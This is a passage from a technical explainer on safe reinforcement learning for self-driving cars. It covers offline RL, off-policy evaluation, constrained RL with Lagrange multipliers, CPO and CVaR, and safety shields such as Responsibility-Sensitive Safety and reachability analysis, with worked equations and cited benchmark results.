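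Suppose the critic gives braking 5 points, keeping speed 4 and squeezing past 9, and that the recorded drivers braked half the time and kept their speed the other half. The log-sum-exp term is 9.02 and the recorded average is 4.5, so the penalty is 4.52 before weighting. About 98 percent of the downward push acts on the value of squeezing past. If that value drops to 2 and the other two stay the same, the penalty falls to 0.85.

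Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the critic's average value for the policy is no higher than the true one. In the robot tests, the critic's estimate was 7 to 43 points too low. The proofs cover simple tables, linear models and some neural networks, but the paper leaves the deep networks that people use in practice for future work. The proofs also concern expected return, an average that can stay high even if the policy causes a disaster in rare cases.

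Conservative value estimates do not necessarily produce cautious driving. If the recorded drivers follow one second behind the car ahead, the penalty favours a one-second gap. An emergency swerve that none of them needed gets a low value, even where it would be the only way to avoid hitting a child. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this excess pessimism by learning from longer stretches of each recording. On D4RL, a standard set of offline learning tasks, their variant outperformed methods that learn from single steps, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform in driving.

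Offline reinforcement learning also has less advantage over imitation when the recorded driver is already good. On recordings of expert behaviour by three simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning scored within 3 points of imitation on two and 28 points higher on the third. When the recordings mixed expert and random behaviour, conservative Q-learning scored more than 90 points and imitation scored 10 or less. Recordings of competent human drivers are probably closer to the expert case.

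### Judging a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would perform from recordings of another. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded drives that the new policy would have been likelier to produce:

w = [π(a₀|s₀) / β(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × …

Each ratio is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the recorded policy's probability of taking it. The estimate is the average, over all recorded drives, of w times the return. It is correct on average if the recorded policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

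The weight of a recorded drive is the product of the probability ratios at each step, so small differences between the old and new policies compound. Suppose a drive lasts ten seconds, with ten decisions a second, and the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each step. The drive's weight is then 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, which can outweigh everything else in the log. The two policies are not very different, since Delavari and colleagues give 1.2 as a usual upper limit for the change in a single PPO update.

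Most drives contain a mixture of higher and lower ratios. If the ratio is 1.2 at half the steps and 0.8 at the other half, in random order, a common rule of thumb gives the number of recorded drives that carry as much information as one test drive by the new policy:

| Length of drive | Steps | Recorded drives per test drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 50 |
| 30 seconds | 300 | 129,000 |
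| 60 seconds | 600 | 17 billion |

This exponential growth is called the "curse of horizon". *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) aims to reduce it by leaving states with negligible influence out of the weights. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that the exponential term appears even when the goal is only to evaluate a single policy. Other refinements weight each reward separately or weight states instead of whole drives. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that neither is guaranteed to reduce the variance for drives of limited length. Developers can also use the estimate of a critic trained on the logs, which usually varies less but brings back the problem of unrecorded actions.

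With human logs, developers also have to estimate β, because nobody knows the probability that a human driver would have steered two degrees further left. Small errors in that estimate multiply in the same way. Worse, if the new policy sometimes does something that no recorded driver did, the log doesn't show the result, so the estimate of the policy's performance leaves out any crash that this action would cause.

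Off-policy evaluation can help developers discard poor candidate policies or compare decisions whose outcomes follow within a second or two, but it can't supply the evidence about rare crashes that a safety case needs. The first drive of a policy trained offline is therefore still a trial, and it should take place in a simulator or on a closed track.

### Imitation with a reward added

The method that Lu and colleagues tested in 2022 trains one policy to do well on two measures at once:

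J(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] + λ · E_D[ log π(a|s) ]

The first part is the return when the policy drives in simulation. The second part is higher when the policy gives a high probability to what the human drivers did in the recordings, D. Its weight is λ (lambda). Both parts guide the policy in familiar situations, but the policy has to rely mostly on the reward in situations that the recordings rarely cover.

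They cut the recordings into 6.4 million ten-second training segments. A separate network, trained on about 86,000 labelled examples, estimated how likely an existing Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss in each scene. The team used its scores to pick out the hardest 1 and 10 percent of a further 4 million segments. All the methods did best when trained on the hardest 10 percent:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress along route, all scenes |
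|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure is a collision or a departure from the road. The 38 percent gain is the reduction from 4.21 to 2.59 in the first column. Over all scenes, the combined method did no better than imitation in simulation, and it covered less of the route. Some of its safety may come from driving more slowly, though in a side experiment a small reward for progress restored much of the distance with little loss of safety.

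The replayed traffic also distorts the failure counts. Lu and colleagues inspected 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of imitation in simulation. In 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of imitation's, a replayed vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where it had been in the recording. A real driver might have braked, so the combined method may be somewhat better than its score. But the replay doesn't explain why the car ended up in a wrong or badly chosen lane in 7 of the combined method's failures and none of imitation's.

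### Reward training for vision-language-action models

Since then, research has moved to larger networks. A vision-language-action (VLA) model starts from a network pretrained on images and text, and learns to turn camera images and a navigation instruction into a driving plan. Developers usually train it by imitation first, then add reinforcement learning in a stage called post-training.

According to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, most of this work uses variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model proposes several plans for the same scene, and a formula or another network scores each one. A plan's advantage is

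A = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four plans score 90, 90, 90 and 30, the last one becomes much less likely. If all four score 90, as often happens in routine scenes, the model learns nothing. Yang and colleagues add that a model that has just been trained by imitation tends to propose plans close to the human one, and reward training can't reinforce a manoeuvre that the model never proposes.

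*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this training: open-loop reinforcement learning, where the model receives the recorded inputs at every step regardless of its decisions, and closed-loop reinforcement learning, where its decisions change its next inputs. Open-loop training can score a plan that no human drove, so it doesn't need a critic to estimate the plan's value. But the score is calculated as if nobody reacts to the car, and the model never has to recover from its own errors.

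The same distinction matters for the test results. NAVSIM v1, the most popular benchmark, has the model plan once from a recording and then rolls the plan forward for a few seconds among traffic that doesn't react. Yang and colleagues class it as open-loop in effect. Bench2Drive is closed-loop and runs in CARLA with traffic that reacts. Their survey lists scores on both for only three systems:

| System | NAVSIM v1 score, open-loop | Bench2Drive success rate, closed-loop |
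|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 31% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 58% |

Of AutoVLA, DriveDPO and EvaDrive, only AutoVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. DriveDPO learned from pairs of better and worse plans, a method closely related to reinforcement learning. EvaDrive has the highest open-loop score in the survey, yet it failed on most of its closed-loop routes. Among the VLA models, open-loop NAVSIM scores mostly lie between 89 and 92, too close together to rank the models with confidence. Closed-loop success rates range from 40 to 74 percent. These are final scores for networks of different sizes and designs, so they don't show how much of the performance came from the reward.

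*CLEAR* (2026) uses closed-loop simulation during training as well. It first trains a VLA model by imitation to output a series of points for the car to follow. It then uses PPO in the CARLA simulator to learn corrections to those points, so reinforcement learning doesn't start from random driving.

Evidence from real vehicles is scarce. Yang and colleagues cite road tests reported for HDP and real-vehicle trials reported for DriveAnchor and RAD-2, but the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and measures all differ. They also cite a response time of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1, but this measures only computing speed. None of these results can be used to estimate a VLA model's crash rate on public roads.

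### Too few crashes to learn from

Careful drivers rarely crash, so their recordings contain the least data about the situations where a policy most needs it. Lu and colleagues' 100,000 miles would contain about 0.2 crashes at the average American rate that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, and six or seven at the rate for San Francisco. Neither is enough to learn which of a driver's many possible actions lead to a crash. Rowe and colleagues argue that collecting more human driving doesn't solve this problem, because most of the new data resembles what was already recorded.

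Developers can show the learner the hard scenes more often. In Lu and colleagues' tests, training on the hardest 10 percent of scenes cut simple imitation's failure rate in the hardest scenes from 9.7 to 5.8 percent. Training on only the hardest 1 percent brought that rate back up to 7.7 percent, and the failure rate over all scenes reached 6.9 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for training on everything. The combined method's performance declined less with so little data, presumably because it could also learn from the reward.

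Driving models can also learn from recordings of mistakes and recoveries. Yang and colleagues describe SpanVLA, which learns from examples of unsafe driving and its correction, and TakeVLA, which learns from human takeovers. TakeVLA had the best closed-loop result among the VLA models they list, but still failed on about a quarter of its routes.

Another method, which takes fewer resources, shifts the car off its recorded path in a reconstructed scene and calculates how it should recover. In Rowe and colleagues' closed-loop tests, adding such data from a system called SimScale raised one planner's average score from 35.7 to 38.1, but lowered its score on the most extreme scenes, where improvement was most needed, from 32.5 to 25.8.

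Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, add dangerous situations missing from recorded driving. They place a parked vehicle and a hidden pedestrian in reconstructed streets, and a rule-based expert demonstrates how to slow down, stop and drive on. After each round of training, they generate more scenes of the kind the model still gets wrong. The model learns by imitating the demonstrations, so this stage isn't reinforcement learning, but it addresses the same shortage of data.

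In the open-loop test, AutoVLA's share of collision-free scenes rose from 26 to 58 percent, and that of another VLA model, ReCogDrive, from 39 to 77 percent. Closed-loop simulation and a test track gave a less tidy picture:

| Stage | AutoVLA, pedestrian collisions in closed loop | ReCogDrive, pedestrian collisions in closed loop | ReCogDrive, safe passes on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36% | 44% | 1 of 5 |
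| After open-loop training | 75% | 10% | 4 of 5 |
| After further closed-loop training | 12% | 5% | 2 of 5 |

Open-loop training improved AutoVLA's open-loop score but more than doubled its collisions when its own decisions moved the car. Closed-loop training corrected this. In track tests with a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy, the version of ReCogDrive that did best in closed-loop simulation did worse than the version before it. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training had concentrated on the first point of each plan at the expense of the rest. However, each version had only five trials, so even the difference between one and four safe passes would arise by chance about one time in five if the two versions were equally safe.

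The models had mainly learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle. They still braked too little once the pedestrian appeared, and on the track no version brought the car to a full stop. The training set also included matching scenes with no pedestrian, to discourage needless braking. When Luo and colleagues left these out, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate in the open-loop test rose from 75 to 94 percent. But its progress score in the empty scenes fell from 0.67 to 0.22, because it braked whether or not a pedestrian was there.

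## Putting a limit on harm into the learning objective

A collision penalty in a reward is difficult to set. If it is too small, the agent drives recklessly, and if it is too large, the agent may hardly drive at all. The same difficulty arose when Luo and colleagues left the empty scenes out of their training set, and one driving model learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there. Constrained reinforcement learning lets developers state how much harm they will accept, and training then adjusts the collision penalty to match.

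### A limit instead of a penalty

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) give an example of how hard it is to choose a penalty by hand. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned high rewards but strayed outside the safe area a great deal. With a weight of 5, it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

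The usual alternative is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a cost c as well as a reward r, and the developers set a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, J_C is the probability that an episode ends in a collision. With discounting, later collisions count for less, just as later rewards do.

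Developers can define several costs, each with its own limit, so they could set a much lower limit for hitting pedestrians than for scraping a kerb. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this separation resembles ordinary safety engineering, which identifies hazards and keeps the system away from them. A cost for striking a person also stays valid when the robot's task changes. For an assessor, separate costs improve on a single reward because each cost can correspond to a written safety requirement.

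Somebody still has to write the cost function correctly, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. If the Tartu developers had moved their red-light penalty into a separate cost, the policy could still have avoided it by driving round the end of the stop line.

### Three updates of the multiplier

Most constrained methods combine the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

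The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, in reward points. Training changes the policy to raise L, and changes λ according to how far the measured cost is from the limit:

λ_new = max( 0, λ + η( J_C(π) − d ) )

η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. In an invented example, d is 0.01 collisions per episode, η is 10,000, λ starts at zero, and the agent drives 1,000 episodes before each update.

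| Update | Collisions in 1,000 episodes | Change in λ | New λ | Added collision risk worth taking for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +400 | 400 | below 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 30 | +200 | 600 | below 1 in 300 |
| 3 | 4 | −60 | 540 | below 1 in 270 |

In the first batch, the collision rate is 0.05, which is 0.04 above the limit, so λ, the penalty per collision, rises by 400. Overtaking early, which gains 2 points, is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 200 chance of a collision. After the third batch the penalty falls again, because the collision rate was below the limit. Training therefore tends to bring the collision rate up to whatever limit the developers set.

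The agent in this example is within the limit by the third batch, but it has had 84 collisions in 3,000 episodes, when the limit would allow about 30. Achiam and colleagues point out that this kind of method guarantees compliance only for the policy it converges to, not for the earlier policies. In one of their tests, a four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. The quantity being limited then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. The same could happen when a car learns to overtake.

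*How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues, 2022) applies the multiplier to driving in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The method learns off-policy, from stored records, so a stored score that included the penalty would become outdated whenever λ changed. It therefore trains separate estimates of reward and risk and combines them only when the agent chooses an action. This also lets an engineer inspect the estimated risk of each manoeuvre, although the estimate may be wrong.

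### Trying to stay within the limit at every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, is meant to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training. It has no multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. From the current policy π_k, it looks for a new policy π that solves

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

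and KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

The averages cover the situations the current policy gets into and the actions the new policy would take there. A is the advantage, which measures how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average behaviour in the same situation. A_C is the equivalent for cost. The method adds the predicted change in cost to the current policy's measured cost and rejects any new policy for which the total is over the limit. Limiting KL, the measure of difference that TerraTransfer also used, keeps the new policy close enough to the current one for the prediction to be reasonable.

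Constrained policy optimization (CPO) has to predict a candidate policy's cost because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, that cost cannot be calculated from the current policy's drives alone. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no small change would bring it back within the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

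Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how badly the prediction can fail:

J_C(π_k+1) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any situation, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the term added to d is about 1,400 times ε. To keep the possible excess below 0.01 collisions, ε would have to be below about 7 in a million. That is hopeless for driving, where one decision not to brake can make a collision nearly certain. The limit on KL doesn't prevent this, because it applies to an average over situations, and the policy can change sharply in a rare one.

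The proof also assumes that the first policy is already within the limit, which would not be true of a car that steers at random. In practice, CPO did better than its bound suggests. On simulated robots it held the cost close to the limit, while the multiplier method often overshot or undershot. Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by including the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state in the cost, which removed nearly all of the remaining excess over the limit.

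But when Ray and colleagues compared the methods on a wider set of tasks, they were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly compared with the simpler multiplier methods. A developer therefore can't rely on CPO to keep every intermediate policy safe.

### What an average allows

A limit of 0.01 collisions per episode permits about 10 collisions in 1,000 episodes, so a policy that has them is working as specified. The limit also applies to an average over all situations. If a tenth of episodes involve a difficult junction, a policy could crash in one in ten of those episodes, have no collisions elsewhere and still meet the limit.

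Some researchers therefore apply the limit to each state. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method that replaces the single λ with λ(s), a penalty weight that depends on the state. Such limits are more rigorous than a limit on the total, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but the agent has to learn the right weight for each state, and it has little data on rare ones. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, class constrained learning as a soft constraint without robust guarantees when obstacles move, and prefer a shield that checks each action before the car carries it out.

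Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, provide figures on how costs vary between episodes. They trained a combination of PPO and the multiplier in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with an average cost limit of 25 per episode, and then tested the final policies:

| Setting | Test episodes with a cost above 25 | Test episodes with a cost above 100 |
|---|---|---|
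| Easy | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Medium | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| Hard | 39.2% | 31.6% |

These shares imply an average cost of at least 27 in the medium setting and 33 in the hard setting, so the policies exceeded even the limit on average cost in both. In the easy setting, the average could have been below 25, although one episode in seven had a cost more than four times that. The test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so results could well be worse on unfamiliar roads.

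Tetteh and Fleming also tried to give the agent earlier warning. In their simulators, collision cost appears only at the moment of impact, and the single λ is updated only after thousands of steps, too slowly to reflect a particular car cutting in. They added a bonus based on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description. The share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6 to 19.4 percent in the hard setting but rose from 14.0 to 32.7 percent in the easy one.

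Part of the improvement may come from driving less. With the bonus, 28.6 percent of the hard episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2 percent without it. On a simulated race track, no policy completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and the average cost rose almost in step with the distance travelled. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) found that three other constrained methods all exceeded the cost limit of 25 on the harder versions of this track, with one reaching 133. It attributed this to the lack of advance warning, but Tetteh and Fleming found that CLIP's scores did not rise before contact there either.

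### Limiting the worst outcomes

A limit can also apply to the bad end of the distribution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes, such as the worst 1 percent of episodes. For a total episode cost C, learners usually calculate it as

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[ max(0, C − z) ] / α }

The best z is the cost at which the worst share of outcomes begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. A chance constraint is simpler and limits the probability that the cost exceeds a given value.

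Over 1,000 episodes, hypothetical policy A has 100 scrapes, each with a harm score of 1, and hypothetical policy B has a single crash with a harm score of 100.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 10 |
| Share of episodes with any cost | 10% | 0.1% |

CVaR differs between the two policies only when α is small enough. The policy with the serious crash would satisfy a chance constraint that allows a cost of 1 or more in at most 1 percent of episodes, but the policy with the scrapes would violate it.

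CVaR also adds no information beyond the average if every collision counts as 1 and ends the episode. With 10 collisions in 1,000 episodes, the CVaR of the worst 50 episodes (5 percent) is 10 divided by 50, or 0.2, which is the average of 0.01 multiplied by 20. Developers have to grade collisions by severity before a risk-sensitive limit can treat hitting a pedestrian differently from hitting a bollard.

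All of these limits are hard to enforce when the harm is rare. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, which is equivalent to a limit of about 1.2 crashes per million episodes of 1 kilometre. A policy exactly at that limit would complete a batch of 1,000 episodes without a crash 99.9 percent of the time, and a policy ten times as dangerous would do so 98.8 percent of the time. In both cases the multiplier would drift down and then jump after a batch with a crash. CVaR makes the shortage of data worse, because only the worst few episodes affect the estimate.

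To learn to limit crashes, the agent must experience many of them, use a cost based on more frequent events such as short gaps, or use a model that predicts crashes. As with any proxy, the agent can learn to keep a gap-based cost low without preventing crashes. A predictive model also needs data about dangerous situations.

### Counting the collisions during training

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to make researchers report harm during training separately from harm afterwards. It provides 18 simulated control tasks with hazards, and recommends reporting the final policy's task performance, whether that policy meets the cost limit, and the cost rate. The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. If the cost measures harm, that total is the sum H from the account of learning risk. A slow learner can have a low cost rate and still have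 a large total, because it trains for more steps.

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of figure for driving in SUMO. Its longest route includes junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, and each agent trained on that route for 2,000 episodes. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard off-policy method, and SAC-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to it. SMBPO and FNI-RL use a learned model of traffic to avoid danger.

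| Method | Collisions in training | Collisions per 100 training episodes | Collision rate in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 556 | 28 | 24% |
| SAC-Lag | 454 | 23 | 17% |
| SMBPO | 459 | 23 | 19% |
| FNI-RL | 340 | 17 | 12% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 284 | 14 | 5% |

Adding the multiplier to SAC cut training collisions by 18 percent, but 454 still occurred. At a busy left turn without traffic lights, SAC-Lag had a lower collision rate than SAC late in training (5 percent against 8 percent) but more collisions over the whole of training (132 against 110). The gap is small given only five runs per method.

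Two learners can also expose people to about the same risk during training and produce policies with quite different operational risk. At a pair of junctions with traffic lights and dense traffic, FNI-RL had 109 training collisions and Hu and colleagues' method had 111, but their collision rates in testing were 9 and 3 percent, respectively.

Hu and colleagues' method uses a model to predict how surrounding vehicles will react. It combines the predicted harm with the model's uncertainty into a risk score and limits that score, so it can discourage an action before the agent has crashed. The test results partly reflect an extra check that altered actions the model rated as high-risk. The agent also received the exact distances and speeds of neighbouring vehicles, and nobody has yet tried the method in a real vehicle.

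These collision rates are far from what an assurance argument would need. The rule of three gives the number of collision-free test episodes that would support each rate at 95 percent confidence:

| Collisions per episode | Source of the rate | Collision-free episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Hu and colleagues' method in testing, longest route | 60 |
| 0.01 | Limit in the invented example | 300 |
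| 0.001 | Limit that Schmidt and colleagues set | 3,000 |
| 0.0000012 | American crash average, 1 km per episode | 2.5 million |

With episodes of 1 kilometre, a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode would allow one collision every 100 kilometres, which is more than 8,000 times the American rate of police-reported crashes. A regulator who uses manual driving as the benchmark for unreasonable risk could not accept that rate, even if the policy always stayed within its limit.

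The limits in these studies are also hard to relate to such a benchmark. Hu and colleagues set theirs at 0.5 on a scale that combines predicted cost with uncertainty, and 0.5 does not correspond to any particular number of injuries per kilometre. To use such a limit in a safety case, developers would have to separately measure the finished policy's crash rate per kilometre, for each level of severity, on roads in its operational design domain.

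## Checking every action with a separate safety layer

A policy can stay within a limit on average harm and still occasionally hit someone. A shield is a separate system between the policy and the car's controls that checks each action and blocks or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, was a simple shield, though the shields in research usually intervene earlier.

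### From a proposal to a safe action

Suppose a car is following a lorry at 20 m/s, and its policy can accelerate, hold its speed, brake gently or brake hard. The policy proposes to accelerate. The checker uses the measured positions and speeds to predict every situation that accelerating could lead to, including one in which the lorry brakes hard. If all of them are safe, the car accelerates.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies the ways a safety layer can intervene when some actions are unsafe as replacement, projection and masking. Replacement swaps the policy's proposed action for a safe one, either a random safe action or a fallback manoeuvre such as braking to a stop in the lane. Projection changes the proposed action as little as possible to make it safe. For example, if the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² and the safety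 layer accepts only braking of at least 2 m/s², the car brakes at 2 m/s².

Masking removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses. For a safe action a, the new probability is

π_safe(a|s) = π(a|s) / (total probability that π gives to safe actions)

Without the mask, a policy might accelerate 60 percent of the time, hold its speed 30 percent, brake gently 8 percent and brake hard 2 percent. If only braking is safe, the masked policy brakes gently 80 percent of the time and hard 20 percent.

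An action counts as safe only if it leaves the car with another safe action. A car doing 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. At 20 metres from a wall, it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. A checker that covered only the next tenth of a second would have approved the action that led there. If the car starts with at least one safe action, and every action the checker allows leads only to situations with another safe action, the car stays safe as long as the checker's model is right.

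That argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it applies equally to random steering on the first day of training and to the finished network. A fixed shield could therefore give engineers something stable to assess under ISO 26262, unlike a policy that is still learning. They can write requirements for the shield, trace them to its code and test it like other software, and that work stays valid through thousands of policy updates. The same shield can protect people during training and in service.

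*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) makes the same point about independence from the learner. Its method builds a shield automatically from requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules over time, such as "never enter a junction while the light is red". Developers still have to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. The paper describes this requirement as unavoidable, and it causes most of the difficulty with shields.

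Shields for driving use simplified models because exact ones quickly become too large. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the work of building a shield from temporal logic grows exponentially with the number of possible states. Another method, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs analysis, becomes infeasible when more than four numbers describe the situation, and one car's position, speed and heading already require four.

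### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) reduces safe driving to a few rules about distance, right of way and visibility. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to using test mileage to demonstrate safety. They wanted no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they assumed. Demonstrating such a low rate statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving.

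Their rule for following another car gives the smallest safe gap, d:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time and a is the most it might accelerate before responding. b_min is the least it will brake afterwards, and b_max is the hardest the front car might brake. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is how far the front car travels while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

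Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less:

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

That is about two seconds of driving. When the gap falls below d, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula makes d just long enough for this response, so each dangerous period ends without a collision and the next one also starts from a safe gap.

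Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says RSS is meant to break safety down into conditions that a program can check. These conditions are close to the partial specifications that Salay and colleagues recommended for learned components. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports the claim that engineers can verify such a checker thoroughly. It used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars obeying the following-distance rules do not collide. It then converted the model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof. None of the learned policies described so far has comparable verification.

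The proof depends on the numbers in the formula, however. Suppose the car keeps exactly 40.4 metres and one assumption is wrong, with everything else at its permitted worst:

| What is different | Gap the car needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m | 23 km/h |
| The front car is doing 18 m/s, but the sensors report 20 | 45.1 m | 22 km/h |
| The rear car manages only 3 m/s² of braking instead of 4 | 58.8 m | 38 km/h |
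| The response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m | 41 km/h |

A real car would often avoid the first of these crashes, because it can usually brake harder than 4 m/s². At 8 m/s² it would stop with more than 20 metres to spare. Krasowski and colleagues also describe shields with a second monitor, which compares the movements the car observes with those the model allows. This monitor can warn that the model is wrong, but only after a movement the model doesn't allow has happened.

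Developers could avoid the problem with the front car's brakes by assuming that the car might stop instantly. The required gap would then be 65.4 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the assumed values. The proof doesn't determine how much bad driving by others a car should allow for, so whoever sets the values has to decide.

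RSS also doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid every crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. This goal is sensible for an engineer and useful in court, but the EU's benchmark is overall risk, so a manufacturer also has to count crashes that were someone else's fault.

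### Calculating where every vehicle could go

Following distances work best when everyone stays in lane. Reachability analysis covers more situations by calculating all the places that a vehicle could get to, instead of guessing its most likely path. If another car can accelerate or brake at up to 11.5 m/s², the region it might occupy extends this far ahead of and behind its constant-speed position:

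| Time ahead | Extra distance each way |
|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 0.9 m |
| 1 second | 5.8 m |
| 2 seconds | 23 m |

After two seconds the region is 46 metres long, plus the length of the car, so a checker that used only physical limits would rarely find room to drive in dense traffic. Wang and Althoff shrink the region by assuming that other drivers obey certain rules, for instance that they don't reverse and that some keep a safe distance. If the checker detects a driver breaking a rule, it changes or drops that assumption.

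The learning agent proposes a trajectory, and the checker calculates where the other vehicles could be during the next two seconds and where its own car could go without entering those regions. Within that space, it looks for the trajectory closest to the agent's proposal that ends in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. This includes being able to stop if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop. The car repeats this process every 0.4 seconds. If the checker finds no safe trajectory, the car continues with the last one it found. When that trajectory ends, the car brakes or accelerates as hard as it can, depending on whether the danger is ahead or behind.

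Wang and Althoff tested the method in simulation on 2,816 forty-second scenes from drone recordings of German motorways. They first ran every scene with the checker on and the agent choosing actions at random, which is about the worst policy a shield could have to correct. The car never caused a collision, but 11.5 percent of the scenes ended in collisions that they attribute to other vehicles. Some of these may have happened because the replayed traffic couldn't react to the car, as in Lu and colleagues' tests, but a real collision could injure people in both cars regardless of which was at fault.

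In about another 18 percent of scenes, the checker could find no safe trajectory from the starting position. Wang and Althoff removed most of these scenes and trained on the remaining 2,352. The shielded agent caused no collisions and never left the road during training. It also learned much faster than an unshielded agent, which crashed or left the road almost constantly for the first third of training.

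The checker took an average of 473 milliseconds per plan, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans. This is too slow for a moving car, although a simulator can be paused until the check finishes. Wang and Althoff used prototype software and expect to speed it up by removing the slower Python parts.

### What the checker can't see

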